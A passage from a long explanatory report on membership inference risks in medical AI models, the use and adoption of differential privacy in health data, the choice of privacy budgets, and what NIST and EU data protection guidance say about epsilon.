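Another common measure is the membership AUC, the chance that a model trained on a record gives it a higher score than a model trained without it. If μ and σ are the means and standard deviations of the two curves,

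membership AUC = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ_in² + σ_out²)).

This gives more than 0.9999 for Anna and 0.56 for Ben. The average over all 1,000 patients is also 0.56, slightly above the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

Risk can be just as uneven in real data. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 models trained on random halves of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. At a 0.1% false positive rate, the attack detected 4% of training photographs overall, but it detected the most exposed photograph 99.9% of the time when that photograph was in the training data. The photographs at greatest risk had wrong labels or showed something odd, such as a boat on land.

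### The audit of seven medical datasets

Knolle and colleagues measured the risk of membership attacks for individual patients in their 2026 audit. This account of their results relies on statements from the universities involved, press coverage and later papers that describe the method. According to the Technical University of Munich's statement *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026), the attacks failed for a large proportion of the data but linked some patients to a model with nearly 100% certainty. The audit used seven datasets of medical images, ECGs and electronic health records. One contained 21,799 ECGs and another 377,110 chest X-rays, according to Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*.

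Patients from under-represented groups faced more risk. Nature Asia's *Health sciences* (2026), a press summary, lists people with rare diseases, people from racial minorities or less common socioeconomic groups, and whichever sex was less common in the dataset. Knolle told Physics World that such patients tend to be over-represented in the top 1% of risk. Ruth Ntumba writes in Imperial College London's account that the number of high-risk patients also rose as models became larger and more complex.

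Audits of this kind can exaggerate the danger. Auditors usually train every shadow model on a random half of the same dataset. Because the halves overlap, the models differ less than models trained on entirely new patients would, so the two bell curves are too narrow. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, show that this can roughly halve the measured variance. Their simplest correction would lower a membership AUC of 0.90 to about 0.82 but leave Anna's at almost 0.999. The correction therefore matters most for patients at moderate risk. It may also overcorrect, since some of the variation comes from randomness in training rather than the choice of patients. The uncorrected figure suits an attacker who has the whole pool of records and only needs to find out which ones the developer used.

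### Why some patients stand out

Models can often predict a patient's sex, age and race from a chest X-ray. If that information made patients easier to single out, removing it might improve both privacy and fairness. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, tested this idea with three pretrained image models and two public X-ray collections. Following the method of Knolle and colleagues, they trained 200 small classifiers per setting on the pretrained models' outputs, each using a random half of the patients.

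How clearly a model picked up a patient's demographics did not predict how exposed that patient was. The association was negligible in all 72 comparisons on CheXpert, the collection that records race. Removing most of the easily readable demographic information also left the attack's success unchanged, but it did improve fairness. With one pretrained model, the gap in how often the classifier called ill people healthy, between patients under 40 and the largest age group, fell from 16.7 to 5.4 percentage points.

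This is compatible with the finding about under-represented groups. Askari and Golnari adjusted for group size, and they note that Knolle and colleagues also attributed part of the excess risk to some groups being small. In the new study, patients were more exposed if they had many findings, rare findings or few similar X-rays in the dataset. Patients from a small minority may be more likely to have few similar X-rays, even if the model does not use race. But these features left most of the variation between patients unexplained, so a hospital could not use them to identify everyone at risk.

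The classifier's training method had a large effect. The table shows CheXpert results for RAD-DINO, an image model pretrained on X-rays.

| Classifier | Diagnostic AUC | Membership AUC | Patients with an image at 0.9 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 77.9% | 0.694 | 1.4% |
| Larger network, 5 passes through the data | 77.0% | 0.694 | 2.9% |
| Larger network, 30 passes | 77.0% | 0.907 | 59.3% |

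The extra 25 passes exposed more than half of the patients without improving the diagnoses. RAD-DINO's pretraining data included CheXpert images, which may inflate these figures. The same pattern appeared on the second X-ray collection, where the share of patients at 0.9 or above rose from 2.8% to 16.9%. With another pretrained model, however, stopping early lowered diagnostic AUC by about 2 points.

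Differential privacy sets the same upper limit on every patient's risk, but patients can still face different risks below that limit. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection*, measured such differences on handwritten digits, treating each digit as a group. The attacker's advantage differed by 4.9 percentage points between the most and least exposed groups after ordinary training, and by 3.5 points after DP-SGD. Two audits based on average behaviour gave gaps of only 1.2 to 2.6 points, and in both DP-SGD wrongly appeared to make the inequality slightly worse. Groups whose records produced larger gradients were more exposed, and Yang and colleagues narrowed the gap further by adjusting the clipping length for each group.

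### Clinical notes and automated audits

Removing names does not prevent these attacks on text either. Sarkar, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *De-identification is not enough*, trained a classifier to assign the 50 most common diagnostic codes to de-identified hospital discharge summaries. An attacker who had obtained a doctor's note could remove the identifiers in the same way and test whether the classifier had been trained on that note.

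With 8,066 training notes of up to 4,000 tokens each, the attack reached an AUC of 0.79 and an advantage of 0.47. If half the tested notes came from the training data, an attacker with that advantage would be right about 73.5% of the time. Halving the number of notes and cutting each to 1,500 tokens reduced the advantage to 0.36, but also lowered the classifier's F1 score from 0.71 to 0.64. Synthetic notes written by GPT-3.5 raised similar privacy concerns when they were nearly as useful as the real notes.

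Dufour and Duncan's attack on a similar coding model had an AUC of only 0.57. Their model trained on over five times as many notes and read just the first 512 tokens of each, so the two results are compatible. Both results are averages, so they don't show how exposed the most unusual patients were.

A hospital could run its own attack before releasing a model, but few clinical teams have the skills. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do the work. Each agent received patient data, written instructions and a trained model that predicted either breast cancer or death in intensive care. The agent then had to program four security tests, including membership inference, without starting code.

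Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 completed all 18 of their runs correctly, while the older GPT-4o completed 11 of 18. The 18 runs cost $12 with Claude and $8 with GPT-4.1, so cost is no longer a good reason to skip a basic audit. But the specified membership test used only four shadow models and reported one overall accuracy figure. An average like that can miss patients like Anna, and a patient-level audit would need many more models. Cheap agents could also help attackers, because an attack takes the same programming skills as an audit.

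### What loose privacy budgets do

Knolle and colleagues recommend differential privacy and strict control over who can use a model. Georg Kaissis, one of the audit's senior authors, told TUM that the modifications "do not affect the model's calculations". That is too optimistic, because many medical models lose substantial accuracy under strict budgets. A looser budget would reduce accuracy less, but *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) concluded from earlier experiments that settings with little loss of accuracy provided "little effective privacy".

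Aerni and colleagues found otherwise when they compared DP-SGD with five informal defences on CIFAR-10, adapting their attack to each one. They planted 500 unusual records, called canaries, to stand in for the most exposed ones. Mislabelled photographs are one example. The last two columns of the table give the share of training records the attack detected at a 0.1% false positive rate.

| Training method | Accuracy | Ordinary records | Canaries |
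|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.1% | 13.4% | 100% |
| RelaxLoss (stops the model fitting its data too closely) | 88.6% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| DFKD (trains the final model on synthetic images) | 91.8% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| Self-supervised learning, two versions | 88.1–88.4% | 2.0–5.8% | 40.6–65.0% |
| SELENA (learns from models that did not see the record) | 92.9% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| HAMP (hides the model's true confidence) | 88.0% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
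| DP-SGD, ε above 3,000 | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| DP-SGD, ε above 100 million | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD, tuned for still higher accuracy | 91.8% | 4.8% | 63.2% |

DFKD looked like the safest informal defence on ordinary records but was nearly the worst on canaries. The attack on HAMP shows why a hospital cannot rely on hiding its model's confidence scores. The attackers submitted 18 shifted or flipped versions of each picture, and seeing which ones the model classified correctly told them much of what the scores would have.

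DP-SGD with ε above 3,000 protected the canaries far better than any informal defence, although its formal guarantee was worthless. Its accuracy was about 6 percentage points below that of the undefended model. Raising that accuracy only slightly, from 91.1% to 91.8%, increased the detection of canaries from 9.5% to 63.2%, and at that point SELENA was both more accurate and somewhat safer.

These results weaken Blanco-Justicia and colleagues' case for dropout and L2 regularization, because that case relied on an average measure of attack success. But Aerni and colleagues did not test either method, and they used no medical data. Their attacker also saw only the finished model, not the updates that hospitals exchange in federated learning.

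Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024) offer a partial explanation in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference Attacks?* The formal guarantee covers an attacker who knows every other record in the training data. Lowy and colleagues instead consider an attacker who knows only a list of 2n people, from which the developer picked n at random. This attacker has to average over all the datasets the developer might have chosen, which makes the target's effect on the output harder to detect.

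They define a second privacy parameter for this attacker, written here as ε′. When δ = 0, the attacker can guess membership correctly at most 1/(1 + e^(−ε′)) of the time. ε′ never exceeds ε and can be much smaller. In one simulation, a procedure that privately selected an option based on six records had ε = 10 but ε′ = 0.123, which limits the attacker to about 53% accuracy. The data included extreme outliers, which help an attacker much more if the attacker knows who else is present. In another simulation, with less extreme data, ε = 28.5 corresponded to ε′ = 2.14, and the limit was about 89%.

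Lowy and colleagues analysed simple selections and averages, not neural networks, so their examples don't show what ε′ would be for a hospital's model. They do not propose replacing ε with ε′, because the attacker's uncertainty can shrink when an organisation releases more information. Without noise, that uncertainty is not enough. Shadow-model audits that train on random halves of a dataset assume an attacker who does not know which other records the developer used, yet they still identify some people almost perfectly.

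*Memorisation bias in medical AI*, a September 2026 study by several of the same researchers, tested loose budgets on ECGs. For each patient, it compared 100 models trained on the patient's earlier records with 100 trained without them, at budgets from ε = 1 to ε = 1,000. With per-record privacy, a substantial share of training records still showed a detectable change at ε = 1. With per-patient privacy, no records in the larger dataset showed a detectable change at any budget, but loose budgets did produce detectable changes in the smaller dataset, in up to 74,070 training records at ε = 1,000.

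On this evidence, the unit of privacy matters more than a small ε, at least when the dataset is very large. The researchers achieved per-patient privacy by keeping only each patient's latest training record, which reduced accuracy and may have made the remaining records easier to protect. The model was also small, at 1.9 million parameters, and a larger one might have memorised more.

### When membership reveals a diagnosis

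Ziller and colleagues wrote in their 2024 study of reconstruction attacks that membership inference has very little practical relevance. Two years later, TUM quoted Daniel Rueckert on the audit's results: "This is not a tolerable risk." Rueckert and Kaissis were senior authors of both papers.

The audit shows that these attacks can't be dismissed just because they hardly worked on average, but it does not show how much harm a successful attack would do. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* argues that detecting membership is not by itself evidence of a privacy risk, especially if the training data was de-identified. It recommends checking how much an attacker must already know about a patient for the attack to work. An attacker who needs most of a patient's record to confirm membership may learn little from the answer, whereas success with only a few details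 would be far more worrying.

What the attacker learns depends mainly on who was eligible for the training data. Ben Glocker, another of the audit's authors, told Imperial that membership may reveal little if a model was trained on a broad population, but can reveal sensitive information if it was trained on people with one disease. Knolle and colleagues' blood-test model was trained only on cancer patients, so confirming membership reveals the diagnosis. If half of the people in the training data had been healthy volunteers and the blood test itself revealed nothing, confirming membership would raise the probability of cancer to about 50%. If the data had come from a general screening programme in which 1% had cancer, the probability would stay at about 1%.

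The risk also depends on how much the record the attacker holds already reveals. Someone with a scan that plainly shows a tumour already knows the diagnosis, and someone who steals a complete hospital file does not need to attack a model. The danger is greatest when the attacker's data reveals little about the patient and the model was trained on a narrowly defined group. Knolle gave TUM a hypothetical example in which a cancer survivor's insurer learns, years later, that her data was used to train a tumour model and charges her more.

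Even a very accurate attack gives convincing results only if there was already some reason to suspect that the target was in the training data. Suppose an attack detects 99.9% of members and wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members. A positive result would raise a prior probability of 1% to 91%, but a prior of 1 in 10,000 to only 9%, so most positives from mass screening of strangers would be false.

The attacker usually needs the exact record from the training data, which is a considerable obstacle. But the memorisation study suggests that a later record from the same patient can sometimes reveal that the patient was in the training data. For one type of model trained on emergency department records, including a patient's data in training detectably changed predictions on 93.5% of the training records and 2.25% of later records from the same patients. Destroying or securing the original record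 therefore does not completely remove the risk.

The two positions are compatible if they refer to different models. Ziller and colleagues made an exception for cases where membership is sensitive, and the audit's main example, a model trained only on cancer patients, is such a case. Their judgement is reasonable for a chest X-ray model trained on everyone who visited a large hospital, where a loose budget may be enough, but it would be hard to defend for a model trained on people with HIV or a psychiatric diagnosis. For a model like that, a hospital has good reason to restrict access or to want a budget near ε = 1 for each patient, which keeps an attacker's 1% suspicion that a patient was in the training data from rising to 3%.

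Memorisation can also harm patients when nobody attacks the model. In simulations, models were more likely to miss a new condition in returning patients whose earlier, healthier records they had trained on. The effect on individual predictions was usually small but sometimes exceeded 70 percentage points. The researchers still detected it in some ECGs recorded more than 25 years after the patient's last training record. The number of extra missed diagnoses was modest, and nobody has yet measured the effect in real clinical use. This harm would also affect patients in broad screening programmes, where learning that someone was in the training data would reveal almost nothing about them.

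## Why few clinical AI systems use differential privacy

Hospitals and clinics have not widely adopted differential privacy, Knolle told Physics World after his audit of medical models. Adoption is hard to measure because organisations describe their deployments in scattered papers, blog posts and talks. *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan, 2025) cites a survey that found at least 42 deployments across all fields. Its own catalogue lists 21, mostly from technology companies, and few of these were machine learning models. The most detailed account from medicine concerns a set of birth records that Israel's health ministry published, not a diagnostic product.

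### Deployments outside medicine

The US Census Bureau is the most prominent user of differential privacy. From 1990 to 2010 it protected census records mainly by swapping details between them. It then found that outsiders could reconstruct individual records from the published tables. Desfontaines writes in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that the bureau tried several remedies and chose differential privacy for the 2020 census because, of the options that stopped the attack, it kept the statistics most useful. In setting the privacy budget, the bureau also aimed for the most accurate data at an acceptable level of protection.

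The privacy guarantee covers one person's record, but its ε depends on which tables are counted. Kulynych and colleagues used ε = 10.6 for the state-level data, while *A robust framework for secure cardiovascular risk prediction* (Tertulino and Alencar, 2026) gives about 17.14 for the census.

Apple adds noise on each phone before collecting data such as which emoji people use. Tertulino and Alencar put its ε at about 8. Apple counts each day's budget separately, so if the daily ε is 8, a person who contributes every day for a month could reach 240 under basic composition. One practitioner told Nanayakkara and colleagues that a guarantee of this kind will "eventually become vacuous" against someone who watches the data over time. Google has used differential privacy to train word prediction for its phone keyboard, which also draws on a very large number of users.

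The US census may not keep using differential privacy. On June 4, 2026, the US Secretary of Commerce banned added noise in all statistics from the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The order requires both agencies to publish coarser categories instead, and to withhold figures only as a last resort. In *An American privacy emergency*, a post that many other researchers signed, Dwork (2026) predicts less useful or fewer statistics, weaker privacy protection, or both. *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (Wang, 2026) also reports that the Census Bureau may publish less. The order does not apply to hospitals, but an American hospital that cites the census as a precedent would now be citing a use of the method that the federal government has banned.

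### Israel's birth registry

In February 2024, Israel's Ministry of Health published a differentially private dataset of 165,915 births from 2014, with ε = 9.98 and δ = 0. Hod and Canetti (2024), in *Differentially Private Release of Israel's National Registry of Live Births*, describe how they designed it with the ministry. They knew of no earlier use of differential privacy for an official release of public health data.

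The heads of epidemiology and de-identification at TIMNA, the ministry's health research platform, managed the project. The other participants were the ministry's chief data officer, its head of data stewardship, the steward of the birth registry, and a biostatistician and a paediatrician from research institutions. Hod and Canetti's list of participants includes no mothers or patient representatives.

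Much of the negotiation was about format. Hod and Canetti first proposed publishing a fixed set of noisy statistics, which is the usual approach. The TIMNA team refused because it wanted a table with one row per birth. Hod and Canetti then suggested synthetic data, which consists of artificial records generated by a program that has learned the patterns in the registry. The team rejected that too, because medical researchers distrust synthetic data and the public might think the government was using fake records to hide something.

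The team changed its mind when Hod and Canetti added a test of "faithfulness", which requires that at least 95% of the released records can be paired one-to-one with similar real ones. Officials later ruled that no row in the release could be unique. Differential privacy does not require this, but the officials believed the public would expect it.

To choose ε, Hod and Canetti first tried their method on public birth records from the United States. Privacy budgets of 1 or less produced data that was not good enough. They looked for the smallest budget that gave each attempt at least a 10% chance of passing every accuracy test, and capped the total at 10 because that was in the middle of the range for earlier deployments. In each attempt, the program used ε = 4 to learn the patterns and 0.99 to test the result. It could repeat both steps until a dataset passed, using a selection method that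 uses only twice the privacy budget of a single attempt, so the total was 2 × (4 + 0.99) = 9.98.

The officials and outside researchers on the project set the accuracy limits in advance, and Hod and Canetti tightened one of them.

| Test | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Largest error in any count or cross-tabulation, as a share of all births | 1% | 0.44% |
| Largest relative error in the count for one category of a single field | factor of 1.4 | factor of 1.28 |
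| Largest error in a group's average number of births per mother | 0.3 | −0.01 |
| Largest error in a group's average birth weight | 100 g | 28.6 g |
| Largest error in a group's average week of birth | 1 week | 0.06 weeks |
| Error in regression coefficients | 30 | 27.2 |
| Average error in regression predictions | 5 g | 0.35 g |
| Records with no similar real counterpart | 5% | 3.9% |

The results themselves contain noise, since each test used the real records. That is how one error came out negative.

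These limits suit common groups better than rare ones. An error of 0.44% is about 730 births, which could exceed the total number of very premature babies born to mothers over 44. The relative-error test protects small categories better, but only for one field at a time. Hod and Canetti had suggested dropping the test because it used so much of the privacy budget, but the TIMNA team insisted that users needed it.

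The ministry released six fields: month of birth, the mother's age, how many children she had given birth to, week of pregnancy, the baby's sex and birth weight. It grouped all of them except month and sex into ranges. It also published the code, the test results and a document explaining which analyses the data can support. It kept the trained generator private to limit the information available to attackers.

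The privacy guarantee applies to each birth separately. The release left out twins and other multiple births, but a mother with two separate births in 2014 has a guarantee of only ε = 19.96. Even for one birth, Hod and Canetti concede that the formal guarantee is very weak against a worst-case attacker, who could go from 1% to 99.5% certainty. They rely on evidence that realistic attackers are much less successful. The registry covers the whole country, so finding out that a birth is in it reveals little. The greater danger is that someone who knows a mother could learn, for instance, that her baby was very premature.

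A hospital could do as the ministry did and set its accuracy requirements first, then search for the smallest privacy budget that meets them. The rest would be harder to copy, because the ministry had a large dataset, simple statistics to preserve and similar public records to practise on. A hospital training a model on a few hundred scans may have none of these.

### How well the usual explanations hold up

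Lost accuracy is the best-supported reason for low adoption, especially with small datasets, where the loss is larger, but it does not fully explain it. The chest X-ray models pretrained on X-rays lost only about 5 points of AUC at ε ≤ 1, and many medical models lose less than that at looser budgets. Hospitals with tasks like these could use differential privacy with a modest loss of accuracy, but there is little sign that they do.

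The extra computation that differential privacy requires is a weaker reason to avoid it than it used to be. Karpontinis and Soufleri (2025), in *DP-CARE*, trained a model to detect stress in social media posts. They froze a pretrained language model and privately trained only the final layer, which has 1,538 of the model's 109 million parameters. Training took 379 seconds on one modest graphics card, compared with 374 seconds without privacy, and needed about 28% more memory. Training a whole network privately still takes considerably more computation, but a hospital that adapts an existing model may not need to train the whole network.

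Expertise is a more serious obstacle. Of the 16 practitioners that Nanayakkara and colleagues interviewed, 14 had doctorates, and one thought it natural that the people who use differential privacy already understand it. Even specialists make mistakes. After the Israeli release, Hod and Canetti found that they had miscalculated how far one birth could change the result of one of their accuracy tests. Eniolade's experiment showed that AI agents can now write basic privacy audits for less than a dollar each, so programming skill may soon matter less. But someone at the hospital would still have to decide what the privacy guarantee should cover and whether the result is good enough.

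Uncertainty about how to choose ε also discourages people from using differential privacy. Hod and Canetti found no explicit guidelines for choosing a value above 1, and one interviewed practitioner said that "people have a hard time choosing privacy parameters". Cyffers argues that constantly saying ε is impossible to set is part of the problem.

Legal pressure did not lead the Israeli registry to adopt differential privacy. Before Hod and Canetti became involved, the ministry had planned to use conventional anonymisation under the same privacy and patients' rights laws. Several interviewees thought examples from other organisations would help them persuade their own legal teams, because lawyers give weight to precedent.

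The interviewees worked in industry and government, and the researchers recruited them through professional contacts. None of the evidence comes from a survey of hospitals. Experiments can show that an obstacle exists, but not how often it is the deciding reason a hospital doesn't use differential privacy.

### The controls that research environments already use

Many health researchers already work under privacy controls that do not involve ε. Data holders in the United Kingdom widely follow the Five Safes framework, which calls for trusted researchers, ethical projects, secure computer systems, data without direct identifiers, and checks on results before they are released. The checks usually rely on statistical disclosure control, which includes methods such as refusing certain queries or slightly altering figures.

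Mizani, Sheikh and Banerjee (2025), in *An empirical assessment of differential privacy in real-world observational data*, tested the effect of applying differential privacy to the results instead. They studied 22,165 people with asthma in UK Biobank, a large British research database. Within a year, 2,714 of them had a serious flare-up. The researchers used logistic regression to estimate an odds ratio for each risk factor, where a ratio above 1 means that people with the factor had higher odds of a flare-up. They then repeated the analysis with differential privacy at 11 privacy budgets, from ε = 10 down to 0.01.

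The results became unstable below ε = ln 2 (about 0.69), the value at which one person's record can at most double the probability of any result. The odds ratio for obesity was 1.27 without noise, 1.15 at ε = 0.69 and 0.63 at ε = 0.1. The last value would make obesity appear to protect people from flare-ups. At even smaller values of ε, the odds ratio exceeded 20 for non-white ethnicity and fell to zero for female sex.

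Estimates for rare conditions became inaccurate with much less noise. Fewer than 1% of participants had chronic kidney disease. In a smaller analysis that matched each case with one similar control, the odds ratio for kidney disease was 1.81 at ε = 5 and 5.32 at ε = 1.1. Noise also created false findings. The association with non-white ethnicity was not statistically significant in the original analysis but became so at ε = 5. The confidence intervals evidently did not account for the added noise, so they would mislead readers who trusted them.

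Results also depended on the random seed, the number that determines which noise the software draws. For recent steroid prescriptions, the estimate moved outside its original confidence interval at ε = 0.1 with one seed and at ε = 5 with another. Mizani and colleagues worry that researchers could try several seeds and report the most convenient result. They suggest fixing the seed in advance or averaging results over several seeds.

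Both remedies, fixing the random seed and averaging several runs, can weaken privacy. Anyone who knows the seed can reproduce the noise, which breaks the privacy guarantee, so the seed would have to stay secret. Averaging four runs, each at ε = 0.69, raises the total ε to about 2.8 under basic composition.

The study did not apply statistical disclosure control to the same analysis, so it shows the drawbacks of differential privacy but not which method protects patients better. Mizani and colleagues note that disclosure control has no formal guarantee and remains vulnerable to attackers with background knowledge, including those trying to learn whether someone was in the data. Researchers need not choose between the two methods, and the study describes two ways to organise the work.

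In one arrangement, researchers never see the records, and the data holder adds noise to every answer. This uses up the privacy budget quickly, because a study needs many intermediate results to handle missing values, find outliers and choose variables. If a total of ε = 5 were split equally among 50 queries, each would get ε = 0.1, the budget at which obesity appeared protective. In the other, trusted researchers work directly with de-identified records inside a secure system, and only published results get noise. The same total would then cover five publications at ε = 1 each.

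The second arrangement fits the way British research environments already work, and it would also suit a hospital that trains a model on its own computers. The hospital needs the privacy guarantee most when it shares the model outside the hospital. Staff can check a table of odds ratios for groups that are too small, but they cannot inspect millions of model parameters for traces of a patient. Access controls protect the records during training and can limit who queries the finished model. However, access controls, removing names and federated learning do not stop a recipient who has the parameters from attacking the model.

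### Budgets justified by precedent

Researchers who do use differential privacy in medicine often defend their ε by citing values used elsewhere. Tertulino and Alencar trained a cardiovascular risk model across five simulated hospitals with ε ≈ 13.4. They call the range from 10 to 15 a widely accepted "sweet spot" for federated learning and cite Apple's 8 and the census's 17.14 as comparable. Karpontinis and Soufleri describe their ε of about 3 as "commonly accepted". Mangala, Rangwala and colleagues (2025) call 5 the "practical threshold" in *Differential Privacy for Secure Machine Learning in Healthcare IoT-Cloud Systems*.

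These values give very different guarantees. An attacker who starts out 1% confident that a record was in the data could become at most 17% confident at ε = 3 and 60% confident at ε = 5. At ε = 13.4, the limit is above 99.9%.

Karpontinis and Soufleri say that work on healthcare and language typically uses ε values from 1 to 8, but the two papers they cite for this are general machine learning papers, one of them the original DP-SGD paper by Abadi and colleagues. They do acknowledge that an ε of 3 is hard to interpret in mental health and that clinicians, ethicists and lawyers should help decide what is acceptable.

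Tertulino and Alencar's second argument is that their budget only needs to stop the server from reconstructing patients' records. That is a reasonable way to defend a large ε, but their records have only six fields, two of them yes-or-no answers about smoking and diabetes, so they lack the protection that a scan gets from its size. Tertulino and Alencar also claim that budgets below 1 typically reduce complex risk models to guessing, which the X-ray results contradict. All 30,000 records in their experiment were synthetic, so no real patient was at risk, but they present the system as a blueprint for real hospitals.

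A privacy budget cannot simply be reused in another setting, because the same ε can apply to different units of data. Apple's figure covers what one person contributes in a day, and the census figure covers one person's record. The cardiovascular figure covers one record at one hospital, so a patient with records at two of the hospitals would have a total ε of 26.8. Karpontinis and Soufleri protect one social media post at ε = 2.85, so someone who wrote five of the posts would have a total ε of about 14.

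Who people have to trust also matters. Apple's noise protects people from Apple itself, while the Census Bureau holds everyone's true answers and adds noise only to what it publishes. The consequences of a leak also differ. Everyone is supposed to be in the census, so confirming that a person took part reveals almost nothing.

A given ε reduces accuracy much less in counts of millions of people than in a model trained on a few hundred scans. The Census Bureau chose its privacy budget to keep a vast number of tables useful. A hospital releasing a single model could find that a much smaller ε keeps the model accurate enough, or that no reasonable ε does.

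Hod and Canetti also relied on precedent to set their upper limit of 10, but they combined it with experiments that showed how much accuracy smaller budgets would lose, so readers can judge the choice. Without such experiments, relying on precedent can lead researchers to choose larger budgets over time, because each large published value makes the next one look normal.

### A public register of budgets

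In 2019, Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan proposed an "Epsilon Registry", where organisations would publish their privacy budgets and explain how they chose them. *Centering Policy and Practice* (2024) describes the registry's aims as shared learning, outside oversight, and pressure on organisations to offer real protection instead of privacy theatre. The proposal covered much more than ε, because ε alone is not enough to compare two systems.

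Progress towards a register of deployments was slow. Desfontaines began a list of known deployments on his blog in 2021, and a company called Oblivious built a first prototype of a register in 2024. Nanayakkara and colleagues then designed a fuller version with three levels of detail. The lowest level requires only basic facts, such as the organisation's name and the purpose of the data. The middle level adds ε and the unit of privacy. The highest adds who must be trusted, how the privacy budget is totalled, whether tuning used any of that budget, and why the organisation made its choices. Ten of their first 21 entries reached the highest level.

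The register went online in 2025. That September, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a proposal to host it, *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025), by Howarth, Altman and colleagues. Public comments closed in December, and the group was still revising the proposal in March 2026, according to OpenDP's *References and resources* page. In a presentation of NIST's plans, Howarth said the institute would launch its own version around August 2026.

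The practitioners who tried the prototype register liked it but doubted that organisations would fill it in. An entry takes time, invites criticism and might later help a regulator build a case. It can also reveal that a company holds sensitive data the public did not know about. One interviewee suspected that companies keep quiet about models trained with differential privacy because they are less confident that the protection works for models than for simple statistics. If so, the register will have the fewest entries on trained models, which are the entries clinical AI needs most.

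Several participants said they would use the register to find a similar deployment and start from its settings. One planned to aim for a lower ε than others used for equally sensitive data. Two others warned that people would copy popular choices even when they were poor. Some of this copying is hazardous because entries have no field for dataset size and most lack any measure of accuracy. Two participants also wanted the full range of (ε, δ) pairs, since a single pair conveys real risks poorly. *We Need a Standard* (2025) adds that organisations still communicate the unit of privacy poorly.

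For a medical model, a useful entry would therefore give the privacy guarantee for a whole patient, the number of patients, the noise settings, and the accuracy with and without privacy. It should also indicate whether everyone in the training data shares a diagnosis. A hospital could then find a deployment with similar patients and risks, and test whether its privacy budget would work on the hospital's own data before adopting it.

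## What laws and official guidance say about epsilon

None of the main American or European rules on health data sets a value for ε. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) report in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* that they know of no data protection authority that has set one. Lawmakers describe acceptable risk in words such as "very small", and hospitals have to show that a model meets that standard.

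### The NIST guidelines

The most detailed official text on differential privacy is *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), from NIST, the US standards institute. It explains how to check a claim that a system is differentially private. NIST published the final version, Special Publication 800-226, in March 2025 and says it covers machine learning as well as statistics (NIST, 2025). The guidelines are advisory, so hospitals are not legally required to follow them.

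The privacy company Captain Compliance summarises NIST's guidance in *Understanding NIST SP 800-226*. In the guidance, Near and colleagues warn that an ε above about 10 may not protect people meaningfully, especially outliers, but they treat the choice of ε as an open research question. They encourage organisations to publish their parameters. Gary Howarth, a co-author, said in NIST's announcement that there is "no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness" and that developers must work it out each time.

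Near and colleagues arrange the parts of a privacy guarantee as a pyramid. The privacy parameters are at the top and depend on everything below, including the unit of privacy, the algorithm, the security of the raw records and how the organisation collected them. A small ε does not protect people whose records an intruder can copy from the server. The safest default unit of privacy is everything one person has contributed.

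Software can also reveal what the noise should hide, through rounding errors in computer arithmetic or differences in response time, so Near and colleagues recommend well-tested libraries over custom code. They also warn that noise can affect small groups more than large ones.

NIST is part of the Department of Commerce, whose secretary has since banned added noise in census statistics. An American hospital therefore cannot assume that federal support for differential privacy is settled.

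### Europe's test of anonymity

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous information, meaning information that nobody can trace to a person by means "reasonably likely to be used". A hospital can therefore publish an anonymous model without following the GDPR. If the model counts as personal data, publishing it discloses patients' health data, and the hospital needs a legal basis and one of the narrow exemptions for such data.

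The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy authorities, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that authorities must judge each case. Under its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood is insignificant, for every person in the training data, that somebody will extract that person's data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, on purpose or by accident.

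The board names differential privacy as an example of what authorities should look for, but does not specify a value for ε. It also expects tests against known attacks, including membership inference and reconstruction, and cautions that passing them "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks". A hospital that cannot document its claim of anonymity may breach the GDPR's accountability duty even if nobody attacks the model.

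The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), still a draft, set out a fuller test. According to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the public could comment until October 30. Data passes the test if it isolates no individual's record, cannot be linked to a person's data elsewhere, and, most importantly for models, supports no "specific and meaningful" inference about an individual.

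Brännvall and colleagues point out that the draft does not mention differential privacy. Its test for inference, however, closely resembles the definition of differential privacy. Suppose an outsider infers something about John Smith from a hospital's output. The board proposes comparing that output with one produced from the same dataset without his data. If the inference works equally well with either output, it reflects knowledge about the population, which the board accepts. If the two outputs lead to a "significantly different" belief about him, the original output relates to him.

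The two datasets in this comparison are neighbouring datasets, and ε limits how far the two beliefs can differ. The EDPB defines a record as all the values known to relate to one individual, including images. Its comparison therefore removes all of a patient's data, so a hospital that reports ε for a single X-ray has not made that comparison.

The board does not say how large a difference is significant. At ε = 1, an estimated 1% chance that a patient was in the training data can rise to 2.7%. A hospital could call that increase insignificant because the patient's data was still very probably not used, while a critic could object that the estimate has nearly tripled.

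Under the draft, an attack can count as successful even if it works against only one person in a large dataset. The board makes an exception where the attacker cannot tell which of many guesses is right, but likelihood-ratio attacks often reveal which guesses are right. A low average attack success rate is therefore a weak defence for a hospital.

It is less clear whether inferring that someone is in a dataset matters, because an inference has to be liable to affect the person's rights or interests. The board's example is a dataset that reveals who belongs to a rowing club. Being in a cancer cohort would surely qualify, but being in a general X-ray dataset might not.

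### How much a failed attack proves

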